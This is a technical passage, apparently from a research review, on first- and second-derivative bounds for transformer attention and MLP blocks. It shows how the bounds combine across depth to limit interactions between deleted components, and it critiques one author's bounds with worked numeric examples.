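Khemais's formula covers only tokens before the current one. A change at the current position $\tau$ also alters the query, and with it the score of every token. The derivative of the output with respect to the query is

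$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial q}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_i p_i(v_i-a)(k_i-\bar k)^\top,\qquad \bar k=\sum_i p_ik_i .$$

The sum is the covariance of values and keys under the attention weights. Multiplying it by $W_Q$ gives the response to $u_\tau$ through the query. The current token also has a key and a value, so the full Jacobian at $j=\tau$ is this query path plus the two paths in Khemais's formula. Castin and colleagues' derivative for a whole sequence has the same three terms.

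In the example with values 4 and 0, let the keys be 1 and −1 and set $d_h=1$. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) × (−1) = 2, so raising the query by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.2. If the two keys were equal, the query would have no effect. The covariance is also zero if the two values are equal or if one token receives all the attention. The three-token example of infinite gain relies on this path, since its covariance grows with $s^2$.

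In the interactions measured on IOI, the S-Inhibition heads write to the last token position, and the Name Movers read what they write through their queries there. A bound on the response to earlier tokens therefore leaves out the main route between the two groups.

### The check on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct

Khemais tested both of his bounds on a forward pass of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. He chose six heads in layers 1 to 28 and two key positions for each, which gave 12 sites. At every site, he perturbed the normalized input in 24 random directions and took the largest response as an estimate of the Jacobian's operator norm. Both bounds were at least as large as the estimate at every site.

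| Bound | Bound divided by the estimate |
|---|---|
| Local bound | 12 to 111, median 71 |
| Weight-only bound | median 170,000, maximum 4.2 million |

As in the curvature tests on small networks, sampling random directions makes the bounds look looser than they are. The effect is stronger here because the model's stream has 1,536 entries. A random unit vector typically has about 1/39 of its length along any given direction, and the best of 24 such vectors has about 1/18. If the score path dominates, even the exact operator norm would look about 18 times too large. The value path responds to up to 128 directions, so random sampling could underestimate it by as little as a factor of 3. Bounds that look 71 times too large at the median could therefore be roughly 4 to 20 times too large.

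Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by computing the norm exactly. The Jacobian has only 128 rows, and the formula gives all its entries.

Sampling explains little of the weight-only bound's looseness, since its median factor would still be over 9,000 after dividing by 18. The bound assumes that the query, key and value matrices each stretch their inputs by the maximum amount, and that the value differs from the average by twice the greatest possible length. Its proof also omits the bias that Qwen2.5 adds to each query, so the bound needs an extra term. The local bound is not affected because it uses the actual query.

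Khemais describes the local bound as tighter than his curvature bound for the MLP, but this is weak evidence about how attention and the MLP differ. The local bound was tested on first derivatives in Qwen, and the curvature bound on second derivatives in much narrower transformers.

### From one token to all tokens

A perturbation in an early layer can spread to many positions before it reaches a later attention sublayer. The usual measure of its total size is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the changes at all positions. In this norm, the factor by which attention can amplify a perturbation can grow with the number of tokens $n$.

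Suppose every position attends only to the first token. If that token's vector changes by $\delta$, each of the $n$ outputs changes by $W_V\delta$. The combined length of $n$ equal changes is $\sqrt n$ times the length of one, so the gain is $\sqrt n\,\|W_V\|$.

Castin and colleagues prove that the gain never grows faster than this when the inputs have length at most $R$. With $A=W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_h}$, their bound for one head with causal masking, in which a token sees only itself and earlier tokens, is

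$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}.$$

The value and score paths can both reach $\sqrt n$ growth because one token can influence every output. The query path cannot reach this growth because each position has its own query. A bound for several heads is the sum of the bounds for each head, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

The growth rate is also the best possible in practice. For unmasked attention with $W_V$ equal to the identity, Castin and colleagues construct inputs with a gain of at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}$. The construction works up to a length that grows exponentially with $R^2$ and, for the BERT and GPT-2 models they checked, is longer than any realistic prompt. They also discuss a bound that does not depend on $n$, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|R^2}$, which would be above $10^{80}$ with the values they report for these models.

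The gain grows more slowly with sequence length $n$ on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues ran sequences of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset through BERT models and a GPT-2 with random weights, and found each Jacobian's operator norm by power iteration. The gain grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so a sequence 16 times as long would have about twice the gain. On inputs they designed to be difficult, it grew like $\sqrt n$.

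In the trained GPT-2, the gain on ordinary text sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues attribute this to normalized vectors having larger norms in longer sequences, so $R$ increases along with $n$. Extrapolating from short prompts to long ones is therefore risky even when the gain appears to grow slowly.

The dependence on length also comes from the choice of norm. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, measure a change by its largest size at any single token. If every input vector changes by at most $c$, the value path changes any one output by at most $c\,\|W_V\|$, because the attention weights sum to 1. The score and query paths each add at most $c\,\|W_V\|\|A\|R^2$. The gain in this norm is therefore at most

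$$\|W_V\|\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)$$

for any number of tokens.

Khemais obtains nearly the same expression by summing his weight-only bound over the earlier tokens, with $\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|/\sqrt{d_h}$ in place of $\|A\|$. His derivation leaves out the query path, but his bound still holds when that path is included, because his estimate for the score path is loose. He allows each value to differ from the average by twice the greatest possible length, while Large and colleagues use a variance inequality to show that the weighted average of these distances is at most the greatest length itself. The factor of 2 this saves on the score path is exactly enough to cover the query path's contribution, again leaving out biases.

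The largest change at any token is a natural measure for interactions, because the readout usually depends only on the last position. This measure also avoids a possible factor of $\sqrt n$ at each attention sublayer.

### How the attention pattern affects the gain

These bounds for whole sequences allow for the worst possible attention pattern. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive one that uses the actual pattern. Let $P$ be the matrix of attention weights, with one row per query position, and $X$ the matrix of normalized inputs. The Jacobian of one head then has norm at most

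$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|\mathcal M(P_i)\|\Big),\qquad \mathcal M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

The matrix $\mathcal M(p)$ is the Jacobian of softmax, which describes how the weights respond to small changes in the scores. Its norm is at most $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. This bound is 0.5 for two equal weights, 0.135 for weights $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, and 0.01 for 100 equal weights, and it equals the norm in all three cases. Softmax is therefore not very sensitive when attention concentrates on one token or spreads evenly over many, and is most sensitive when two tokens share it equally.

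Yudin and colleagues tested the result on ViT-L, an image model that divides each picture into 196 tokens. Their estimate of the softmax norm was 3.5% too large on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier estimate. On 5,000 images, their bound on the whole Jacobian was tighter than the earlier bounds for every head and layer. In the worst case, their bound grows in proportion to $n$, while the earlier bound of Castin and colleagues grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, but with 196 tokens the smaller softmax term more than offset this difference.

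The formula also holds for language models, because a causal mask only sets some of the attention weights to zero. The ViT-L test doesn't show how tight the formula is for language models, particularly on prompts of thousands of tokens.

Attention can have a large gain even when it is spread evenly. With equal weights, the softmax norm is $1/n$, but $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$, so the factors of $n$ cancel in the product. In the three-token example, the weights are equal and the gain grows without limit. The gain through the query path depends on whether tokens with different values also have different keys. When the activations are available, it is therefore better to compute the covariance directly than to multiply separate norms for the softmax and the inputs.

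### Amplification and bending

A map can have a large gain and still be linear. If a head's attention weights stayed fixed, its output would be a linear function of its inputs. Multiplying $W_V$ by 100 would multiply the gain by 100, but the effects of two fixed changes to the inputs would still add exactly.

A bound on the size of attention's Jacobian can't show how far attention departs from an affine map, because an affine map can have a Jacobian of any size. The departure depends on how much the Jacobian changes, which the second derivative measures. Khemais is therefore mistaken to present his Jacobian bound as a measure of this departure, and to suggest that it could supply the constant missing from the condition of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, under which interactions vanish if the downstream computation is affine. The Jacobian's size still matters for deletions, because it limits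 how much the later component's write-in can change.

The simplest case of bending is a head that chooses between two tokens. If $s$ is the difference between their scores, the first token has weight $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the sigmoid function, and the output is

$$a=v_2+\sigma(s)(v_1-v_2).$$

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is at most 0.25. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give 0.25 as the sigmoid's exact Lipschitz constant and correct an earlier value of 1. The second derivative is $\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)$. Its magnitude is largest, at $1/(6\sqrt3)$ or about 0.096, when one token has 79% of the attention. It is zero at equal weights, where the head amplifies a small change in score the most.

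Two earlier components might each change $s$ by writing to the position where the head forms its query. With values of 4 and 0, the interaction in the head's output is at most 4 × 0.096 = 0.385 times the product of the two score changes. The table compares this bound with the exact interaction.

| Initial $s$ | Each change to $s$ | Effect of one change | Effect of both | Interaction | Bound on its size |
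|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0.924 | 1.848 | 0 | 0.385 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.924 | 1.523 | −0.325 | 0.385 |
| 4 | −3 | −1.004 | −3.451 | −1.444 | 3.464 |

The changes in the first two rows have the same size and the same separate effects, but those effects add exactly only in the first row. There, $s$ moves from −1 to 1, and the curvature on one side of zero cancels the curvature on the other.

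The last row resembles a pair of backups. The head starts with 98% of its attention on the first token. Either change alone leaves 73% there, but both together leave only 12%. The second derivative at the starting point would predict an interaction of only −0.61, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. The largest second derivative avoids this underestimate but gives a bound more than twice the size of the true interaction.

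For large enough changes in score, the curvature bound is weaker than the limit set by the output's range. The output always lies between 0 and 4, so no interaction in it can exceed 8. When each change in score is 5, the curvature bound is 9.6.

### Second derivatives with many tokens

With many tokens, heads can bend in other ways too. Suppose one perturbation changes the scores at the rates $\alpha_i$ and the values at the rates $v_i^\alpha$, while the other changes them at the rates $\beta_i$ and $v_i^\beta$. Let $\chi_i$ be the mixed second derivative of each score, which is nonzero when one perturbation changes the query and the other a key. Differentiating the weighted average twice gives

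$$\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha,v^\beta)+\mathrm{Cov}(\beta,v^\alpha)+\mathrm{Cov}(\chi,v)+\mathrm E\big[(\alpha-\bar\alpha)(\beta-\bar\beta)(v-a)\big],$$

where the averages and covariances use the attention weights. The first two terms arise when one perturbation moves attention between tokens whose values the other has changed. The third comes from the product of queries and keys. The last is the curvature of softmax itself, and for two tokens it reduces to the sigmoid's second derivative.

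Much of the published work on attention's smoothness, including the bounds of Kim et al., Castin et al. and Yudin et al., covers only first derivatives. Petrov et al. bound second derivatives of attention, but with respect to the query, key and value matrices. Their bounds on the curvature of the loss grow with up to the sixth power of the input's norm. These results could help with two weight edits in one attention layer, but they don't describe how a head responds to two changes arriving from earlier layers.

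Large and colleagues distinguish three second-derivative constants for any part of a network: one for two changes to its weights, one for a change to its weights and a change to its input, and one for two changes to its input. When the later perturbation is a weight edit, the weight-and-input constant corresponds to the moving write-in term of the mixed derivative, and the two-input constant corresponds to the later curvature term.

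The second derivative of attention with respect to the queries, keys and values is at most 3 for any number of tokens, with or without a mask. This requires each query, key and value to have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, and the dot products to be divided by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$. Here, the size of a change is the sum of the largest root-mean-square changes in any query, any key and any value.

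In a one-dimensional example with keys of 1 and −1 and values equal to the keys, the output for a query $q$ is $\tanh(q)$. Its second derivative is at most 0.77, so the bound is about four times too large here.

These conditions keep all scores between −1 and 1, but trained models can have much larger scores. Let $S$ be the largest score that the lengths of the queries and keys allow, and suppose we measure every change relative to the greatest length of the vector it affects. Repeating the proof with this scale gives a constant of $2S^2+S$ for $S\ge1$, which is 3 when $S=1$. The corresponding bound on the first derivative grows only in proportion to $S$. By Castin and colleagues' estimates for BERT and GPT-2, inputs of realistic length could produce scores of around 100 or more, which would put the constant above 20,000.

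The exact formula avoids this growth at a given input because it uses the attention weights that occur there. One run of the model provides everything in the formula except the two changes. But a bound on the interaction must hold for every combination of perturbation strengths, and a head that hardly bends a perturbation in the intact model can bend it strongly once part of the head's input is missing.

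## How are bounds on single blocks combined across depth?

The bounds so far each cover one part of one block. The chain rule combines them, first for gains and then for curvature.

### Gains multiply

If one map stretches a change by at most $L_g$ and the next map by at most $L_f$, the two together stretch it by at most $L_fL_g$. In a residual step $x+B(x)$, the stream carries the change forward as it is, and the branch $B$ adds at most $L_B$ times its size. The gain of the step is therefore at most $1+L_B$. A transformer block consists of two such steps, so its gain satisfies

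$$G\le(1+L_{\text{attn}})(1+L_{\text{MLP}}),$$

where each branch gain includes the normalization at the start of the branch. Branch gains of 0.2 and 0.25, for example, give a block gain of at most 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

All factors in such a product must use the same norm. The largest change at any token is again a convenient norm, because a bound on the MLP at one position then holds for the whole sequence.

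Khemais suggests multiplying per-layer factors to bound how strongly a change in an earlier layer affects a later one, but he does not carry this out. His factor for attention covers only a head's response to its normalized input. The full factor for an attention layer would multiply this by the gain of the normalization and the norm of the head's output matrix, sum over heads, and add 1 for the residual stream.

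### The curvature rule

Let $h=f\circ g$, so that $g$ acts first. By the chain rule, $Dh(x)=Df(g(x))\,Dg(x)$. To compare this Jacobian at two points, add and subtract $Df(g(x))\,Dg(y)$:

$$Dh(x)-Dh(y)=Df(g(x))\big[Dg(x)-Dg(y)\big]+\big[Df(g(x))-Df(g(y))\big]Dg(y).$$

The first term has norm at most $L_f\Lambda_g\|x-y\|$. In the second, the inputs of $f$ differ by at most $L_g\|x-y\|$, so its Jacobian changes by at most $\Lambda_fL_g\|x-y\|$, and $Dg(y)$ contributes another factor $L_g$. Together,

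$$\Lambda_h\le L_f\,\Lambda_g+L_g^2\,\Lambda_f .$$

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this rule in order to certify that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. The inner gain is squared because curvature describes the response to two changes, and $g$ can stretch both. For example, if $g$ triples its input and $f$ squares its input, then $f(g(x)) = 9x^2$, whose second derivative is 18, or $3^2\times2$. In the opposite order, $g(f(x)) = 3x^2$, whose second derivative is 6, or $3\times2$.

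The proof compares Jacobians at two points and uses no second derivatives, so it also covers activation functions whose slope is continuous but has a kink, such as the usual form of ELU.

In a residual step, the stream is linear and adds no curvature, so $x+B(x)$ has the same curvature constant as $B$. For a block with attention followed by an MLP, the rule gives

$$\Lambda\le(1+L_{\text{MLP}})\,\Lambda_{\text{attn}}+(1+L_{\text{attn}})^2\,\Lambda_{\text{MLP}} .$$

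Here $\Lambda_{\text{MLP}}$ is the constant that Khemais derived for normalization and MLP together, and $\Lambda_{\text{attn}}$ is the corresponding constant for normalization and attention.

### From one block to many

Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for any number of blocks. Suppose there are four, each with gain 1.5 and curvature constant 0.1.

| Blocks combined | Gain | Curvature passed on from earlier blocks | Curvature added by the last block | Total curvature |
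|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.563 | 0.506 | 1.069 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 1.603 | 1.139 | 2.742 |

For $n$ blocks with gains $G_i$ and curvature constants $\Lambda_i$, unrolling the recursion gives a sum with one term per block:

$$\Lambda_{1\ldots n}\le\sum_{m=1}^n\Big(\prod_{i<m}G_i\Big)^2\Lambda_m\prod_{i>m}G_i .$$

In the example, the four terms are 0.338, 0.506, 0.759 and 1.139. Later blocks contribute more because both changes have grown by the time they reach those blocks. With eight such blocks, the gain bound is 25.6 and the curvature bound is 84.2. If every gain were 1, which some training methods enforce, the curvature bound would be the sum of the $\Lambda_m$, or 0.4 for four blocks.

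These bounds can be exact. Let each of four blocks map a number $x$ to $1.5x+0.05x^2$, with inputs to the first block between −1 and 0. Each block has gain 1.5 and curvature 0.1, and the second derivative of the four blocks composed is exactly 2.742 at 0. If the second and fourth blocks instead use $-0.05x^2$, their terms partly cancel the others, and the second derivative at 0 has size only 0.55. The rule cannot account for this cancellation because it uses only the sizes of the gains and curvatures, not their signs.

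Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, gave an earlier formula. They divide a function's curvature by its slope, so that rescaling the function leaves the measure essentially unchanged. For functions of one variable, the normalized curvature $c=|f''/f'|$ of a composition satisfies

$$c\le\sum_{m=1}^n c_m\prod_{i<m}|f_i'| .$$

(Their printed version also includes the slope of layer $m$ in the product, which makes the bound too small when slopes are below 1. Their proof supports the version above.) In the four-block example, each $c_m$ is 0.1/1.5 and the sum is 0.542. Multiplying that sum by the total gain of 5.06 gives 2.742 again.

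For functions of many variables, Srinivas and colleagues multiply each term by the width of the layer, but the result is not a valid bound. One counterexample is $s(x)+s(-x)$, where $s(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ is a smooth version of ReLU. At 0, the two slopes cancel while the second derivatives add to ½. Without the small constant that they add to the denominator, the normalized curvature of the sum is therefore unbounded near 0, but their formula gives a finite value. This matters little for their purpose, which was mainly to design a training penalty.

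Their proof starts by writing the second derivative of a composition exactly as a sum over layers, and this expansion remains valid. In each term, the earlier layers carry two changes to one layer, that layer's second derivative combines them, and the later layers' Jacobians carry the result to the output. Taking norms term by term gives the sum above for $n$ blocks.

### Two perturbed layers

That sum is for the case where both perturbations enter before the first block. When they enter at different depths, the sum has fewer terms. Let the earlier perturbation be in block $p$ and the later one in block $q$. We can track three bounds through the network. $A$ bounds how fast the stream changes with the strength of the earlier perturbation, $B$ does the same for the later perturbation, and $C$ bounds the mixed second derivative of the stream.

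1. After block $p$, set $A=\|a\|$, the size of the change in that block's output, and $B=C=0$.
2. For each block between $p$ and $q$, multiply $A$ by $G_i$.
3. At block $q$, let $M$ and $L_\mu$ be the largest size and the gain of the write-in that the perturbation removes. Set $C=L_\mu A$ and $B=M$, then multiply $A$ by $G_q$.
4. For each later block, replace $C$ by $G_iC+\Lambda_iAB$, then multiply $A$ and $B$ by $G_i$.
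5. If the readout is linear and multiplies a change by at most $w$, then $|I|\le wC$.

A final normalization counts as one more step of type 4, without the 1 for the stream. Written out in full, the procedure gives

$$|I|\le w\,\|a\|\prod_{p<i<q}G_i\,\Big[\,L_\mu\prod_{i>q}G_i+M\,G_q\sum_{m>q}\Lambda_m\Big(\prod_{q<i<m}G_i\Big)^2\prod_{i>m}G_i\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the moving write-in from the mixed-derivative expansion, and the second is the later curvature. Every block after $q$ contributes a curvature term because both perturbations reach it, but the blocks between the two layers do not, since only one perturbation reaches them.

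For example, suppose six blocks each have gain 1.5 and curvature 0.1, and we delete the write-ins of blocks 1 and 3. Both deleted write-ins have size 1, and the one in block 3 has gain 0.5.

| After block | $A$ | $B$ | Moving write-in | Later curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 5.063 | 2.25 | 1.688 | 0.844 |
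| 6 | 7.594 | 3.375 | 2.531 | 2.405 |

With $w=1$, the chained curvature bound on the interaction is 2.531 + 2.405 = 4.94. The interaction is also the difference between two effects of the later deletion, each of size at most $B=3.375$, so it is at most $2wB=6.75$. The curvature bound is smaller here, but it grows faster with depth. With two more blocks of the same kind, it is 20.7, while the simpler bound is 15.2. It is therefore worth computing $2wA$ and $2wB$ as well as the curvature bound and using the smallest of the three.

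The procedure also shows that the stream entering a block stays within a distance $A+B$ of its original value. We can therefore compute each block's constants on a ball of that radius around that value before moving on to the next block.

Finite derivative bounds always exist on bounded regions. *Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps* (2026) combines first- and second-derivative bounds for attention and MLP layers into bounds for every transformer block. The constants in these bounds depend on the size of the inputs and weights and on the smoothness of the activation function, but not directly on the width $d$. The constants may still grow with width in practice, because normalized vectors have length around $\sqrt d$.

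*Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (2024) also bounds the derivatives of whole blocks, and warns that the bound for layer normalization depends strongly on the set of inputs and can cause problems in later layers. The two-layer procedure has the same problem because $A+B$ grows with depth. Once $A+B$ exceeds the length of the stream, the region includes the zero vector, where only the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the normalization's derivatives finite.

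### When depth does not matter

Large and colleagues describe a residual network whose curvature bound is the same at any depth. Each of its $L$ steps multiplies the stream by $(L-1)/L$ and adds $1/L$ times the output of a module with gain 1. Each step then has gain at most 1 and curvature constant $\gamma/L$, where $\gamma$ is the module's constant for two changes to its input. The constants of the $L$ steps add up to $\gamma$.

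For changes to the weights of all steps at once, they prove a bound of $\alpha+\beta+\gamma/3$, where $\alpha$ is the module's constant for two weight changes, $\beta$ is the constant for a weight change and an input change, and $\gamma$ is the constant for two input changes. The $\alpha$ term covers two changes in the same step, the $\beta$ term covers a change that reaches a later step whose weights have also changed, and the $\gamma/3$ term covers two changes that both reach a later step. The factor of one third arises because a step at a fraction $t$ of the depth has received only that fraction of each change, and $t^2$ averages to one third over the depth.

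Standard transformers add their branches without scaling them down, so this result does not apply to them directly. A weaker version holds if the branch gains are small. Since $1+L_B\le e^{L_B}$, the total gain is at most $e$ raised to the sum of all branch gains, however many blocks there are.

### Multiplying linear parts before taking norms

A product of norms allows for the worst alignment between layers, as it does between the matrices of an MLP. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged.

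Entesari and colleagues reduce this loss with a loop transformation, which they take from a 2023 paper by Fazlyab and others. Consider a residual layer $Hx+G\,\phi(Wx)$, where $H$, $G$ and $W$ are matrices and the slope of the activation function $\phi$ always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The simple bound on its gain is $\|H\|+\beta\|G\|\|W\|$. The loop transformation splits $\phi$ into a linear function with the middle slope and a remainder,

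$$\phi(z)=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,z+\psi(z),$$

where the slope of $\psi$ has size at most $(\beta-\alpha)/2$. Adding the linear function to $H$ gives the bound

$$\Big\|H+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}GW\Big\|+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\|G\|\|W\| .$$

If $\phi$ has slopes between 0 and 1, the simple bound for $x-\phi(x)$ is 1 + 1 = 2, while the new bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the best possible. For $x+\phi(x)$ both bounds are 2, so the new method helps only when the branch partly cancels the stream.

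Let $\hat H_i$ be the combined linear part of layer $i$. After $k$ layers, the output is the linear term $\hat H_k\cdots\hat H_1x$ plus one term for each remainder $\psi$. The algorithm multiplies the matrices in each term before taking a norm, so the linear parts in the example with doubling and halving would contribute 1 instead of 4. The resulting gain is never larger than the simple product, and the curvature rule can use it instead.

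A transformer block does not have the form $Hx+G\phi(Wx)$, because normalization comes before $W$, attention weights depend on the input, and a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the input. The same idea could still help if we use each block's Jacobian on the intact run as its linear part, multiply these Jacobians across depth, and use norms to bound only each block's deviation from its linear part.

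### Fixing one of the two points

An ordinary Lipschitz constant covers every pair of points in a region. Entesari and colleagues define an anchored Lipschitz constant that fixes one of the points at the actual input $x$:

$$L_f(x)=\sup_{y\ne x}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|} .$$

The function tanh has an ordinary Lipschitz constant of 1, its slope at 0. Anchored at 2, its constant is just under 0.582, the largest slope of any line from that point on the curve to another. The derivative at 2 is only 0.07, but it does not bound the effect of a large change in the input.

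The Jacobian has an anchored constant $\Lambda(x)$ of the same kind. For a composition, Entesari and colleagues prove

$$\Lambda_h(x)\le L_f\,\Lambda_g(x)+\|Dg(x)\|\,\Lambda_f(g(x))\,L_g(x) .$$

One of the two inner gains is now the norm of the actual Jacobian at $x$. The outer gain $L_f$ stays unanchored because $f$ also acts on the perturbed input. If each block in the four-block example has a Jacobian of norm 1.1 at the actual input, and the other constants stay the same, the curvature bound falls from 2.742 to 1.57.

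Anchored constants are well suited to the frozen-activation gap, which compares one perturbed run with the intact run. The single-block theorem's bound $\tfrac12\Lambda\|\eta\|^2$ on the remainder still holds when $\Lambda$ is anchored at the intact stream.

For the double difference they are less effective. With two fixed changes $a$ and $b$, the interaction depends on how the Jacobian differs between pairs of perturbed points, neither of which need be the intact one. Comparing each with the intact point gives

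$$|I|\le\Lambda(x)\,\min(\|a\|,\|b\|)\,\big(\|a\|+\|b\|\big).$$

When the two changes have equal size, this is twice the usual expression $\Lambda\|a\|\|b\|$, so anchoring helps only if it reduces the constant by more than half.

### Round-off errors in a transformer

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, carry out a complete chain of first-derivative bounds for a transformer. They study round-off errors, which arise because computers store numbers with limited precision. In single precision, each operation can introduce a relative error of up to $u\approx6\times10^{-8}$. Each part of the network passes on the error in its input and adds a new one, so that

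$$\text{error out}\le\text{new error}+\kappa\times\text{error in}+\text{second-order terms}.$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is a gain for relative changes. Budzinskiy and colleagues measure the error by the largest relative change in any entry.

They first bound $\kappa$ for each part of a transformer with one attention head per layer and a ReLU MLP. For root-mean-square normalization, $\kappa$ is at most 2. For LayerNorm it can be arbitrarily large, because subtracting the mean from an entry close to the mean leaves a small number with a large relative error. The bound for attention grows with the square of the input's norm. If normalization comes first, the bound instead contains the factor $1+4d\|W_K^\top W_Q\|/\sqrt{d_h}$, which does not depend on the input. Another factor accounts for values that nearly cancel in the weighted average.

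They then combine the parts. In each residual step, an incoming error arrives once through the stream and up to twice through the normalization, which gives a factor of 3. A block has two such steps, for a factor of 9. After $L$ blocks, the accumulated error is at most

$$\frac{9^L}{8}\,(6n+23d+D)\,u$$

times further factors for cancellation and for the query and key matrices. Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the width of the stream and $D$ the number of hidden units in the MLP. With LayerNorm, the 9 becomes 16.

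The other factors are all at least 1, so the expression above is the smallest value the bound can have. For 100 tokens, a width of 768 and 3,072 hidden units, this value exceeds 1 after only four blocks, so the bound allows a relative error of 100%.

In simulations with random weights, the average error grew almost exponentially over 40 identical blocks, but the median was orders of magnitude lower. When Budzinskiy and colleagues scaled up the product of the key and query matrices, $W_K^\top W_Q$, the error grew roughly in proportion to the product's norm with 10 blocks and to the square of its norm with 20. The bound has one such factor per block, so it could grow much faster, with up to the 10th or 20th power of the norm. For a single attention layer, by contrast, the error grew with the square of the input's length, matching the bound for that layer. Most of the bound's excess over the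 observed error therefore seems to come from multiplying worst cases across blocks.

This analysis provides a template for the gains in the two-layer formula, but it has no counterpart to the curvature terms. Errors from two sources add to first order, so any interaction between them is in the second-order terms. Budzinskiy and colleagues don't specify the constant in those terms for attention, noting that they could derive it but that it would probably not be very informative for their purposes. Round-off errors are so small that their products rarely matter. Deletions make far larger changes, so their second-order terms can be as large as the separate effects.

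## How loose are the combined bounds, and what makes them tighter?

Multiplying the largest Jacobian norms of several layers gives the true maximum only if the same input and direction are the worst case for every layer, which rarely happens.

Multiplying the layers' maximum slopes gives a loose bound when the layers are steepest at different inputs. Suppose the first layer computes tanh and the second squares the result. The slope of tanh is at most 1, which it reaches at 0. The slope of the square is at most 2, which it approaches as tanh approaches 1. The product of these limits is 2, but the slope of the whole function never exceeds 0.77, because tanh is nearly flat where the square is steepest.

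The bound can be much looser when the layers stretch different directions. Suppose each of ten layers multiplies the stream by 10 along one direction and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. If the ten directions are perpendicular to one another, the layers together stretch no vector by more than a factor of 10, but the product of their norms is $10^{10}$.

Trained models seem to be closer to this example than to perfect alignment. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact block Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. It compared the 64 leading output directions of each block with the 64 input directions that the next block stretches most, and found that the overlap was close to chance in all three models. For Llama's stream of 4,096 entries, chance means that about 1.6% of the squared length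 of a vector along a leading output direction lies in the next block's leading input directions. The overlap was also near chance in OLMo before training, so the low overlap seems to come mostly from the architecture.

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 Llama blocks. The product had an effective rank of about 7, so roughly seven of the 4,096 input directions account for most of the response at the output. The product's norm is therefore at least 25 times its root-mean-square gain over random directions, and even the exact norm would overestimate the effect of most changes. But write-ins are not random and may well lie along one of the seven directions, so it is safer to apply the product to the actual change than to assume a typical gain.

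These Jacobians come from blocks that process a single token in isolation. The token attends only to itself, so the measurements leave out the score and query paths and any effect of one token on another. The alignment might differ on full prompts.

### How looseness compounds

Khemais's local bound for an attention head was a median of 71 times his sampled estimate. If every layer's bound were this loose and the factors multiplied, a bound over ten layers would be too large by a factor of $71^{10}$, or about $3\times10^{18}$. With a more plausible factor of 4 to 20 per layer, it would still be too large by a factor of between a million and ten trillion.

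The residual stream reduces this growth because it contributes exactly 1 to each layer's gain. Suppose a branch has a true gain of 0.1 and a bound of 7.1. The layer's bound is then 8.1 instead of 1.1, which is too large by a factor of 7.4. Over ten layers, this factor compounds to about $5\times10^8$.

We can avoid multiplying the factors by multiplying the Jacobian matrices first and taking the norm of the result. A method that overestimates norms by a factor of 71 then does so only once. However, the method must not underestimate the norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known gains, warns that power iteration, a common way to compute the norm of a large matrix, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives a number too small to be a valid bound. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above.

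Loose curvature constants do less harm than loose gains. In the formula for two perturbed layers, every curvature term contains exactly one curvature constant, so if all the constants are 1,000 times too large, the sum of these terms is also 1,000 times too large, at any depth. Overestimated gains compound across blocks, and they do so twice because two changes pass through the same blocks. If each gain is twice its true value, six blocks inflate the next block's curvature term by a factor of $2^{12}=4{,}096$, which exceeds the looseness of Khemais's curvature constants in his own tests. Tightening the gains first is therefore more useful when a bound has to cover many blocks.

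### Exact derivatives at one input

Automatic differentiation, the method used to compute gradients during training, can multiply the exact Jacobians of all blocks. It can also carry one particular change through the network without forming any matrix, and differentiate a second time to get the mixed derivative. These results include every alignment and cancellation between layers. But they are exact only for one input and one pair of perturbation strengths, so they can miss more than half of an interaction. This happens in the earlier example, where a head switches its attention to another token only when both changes are present.

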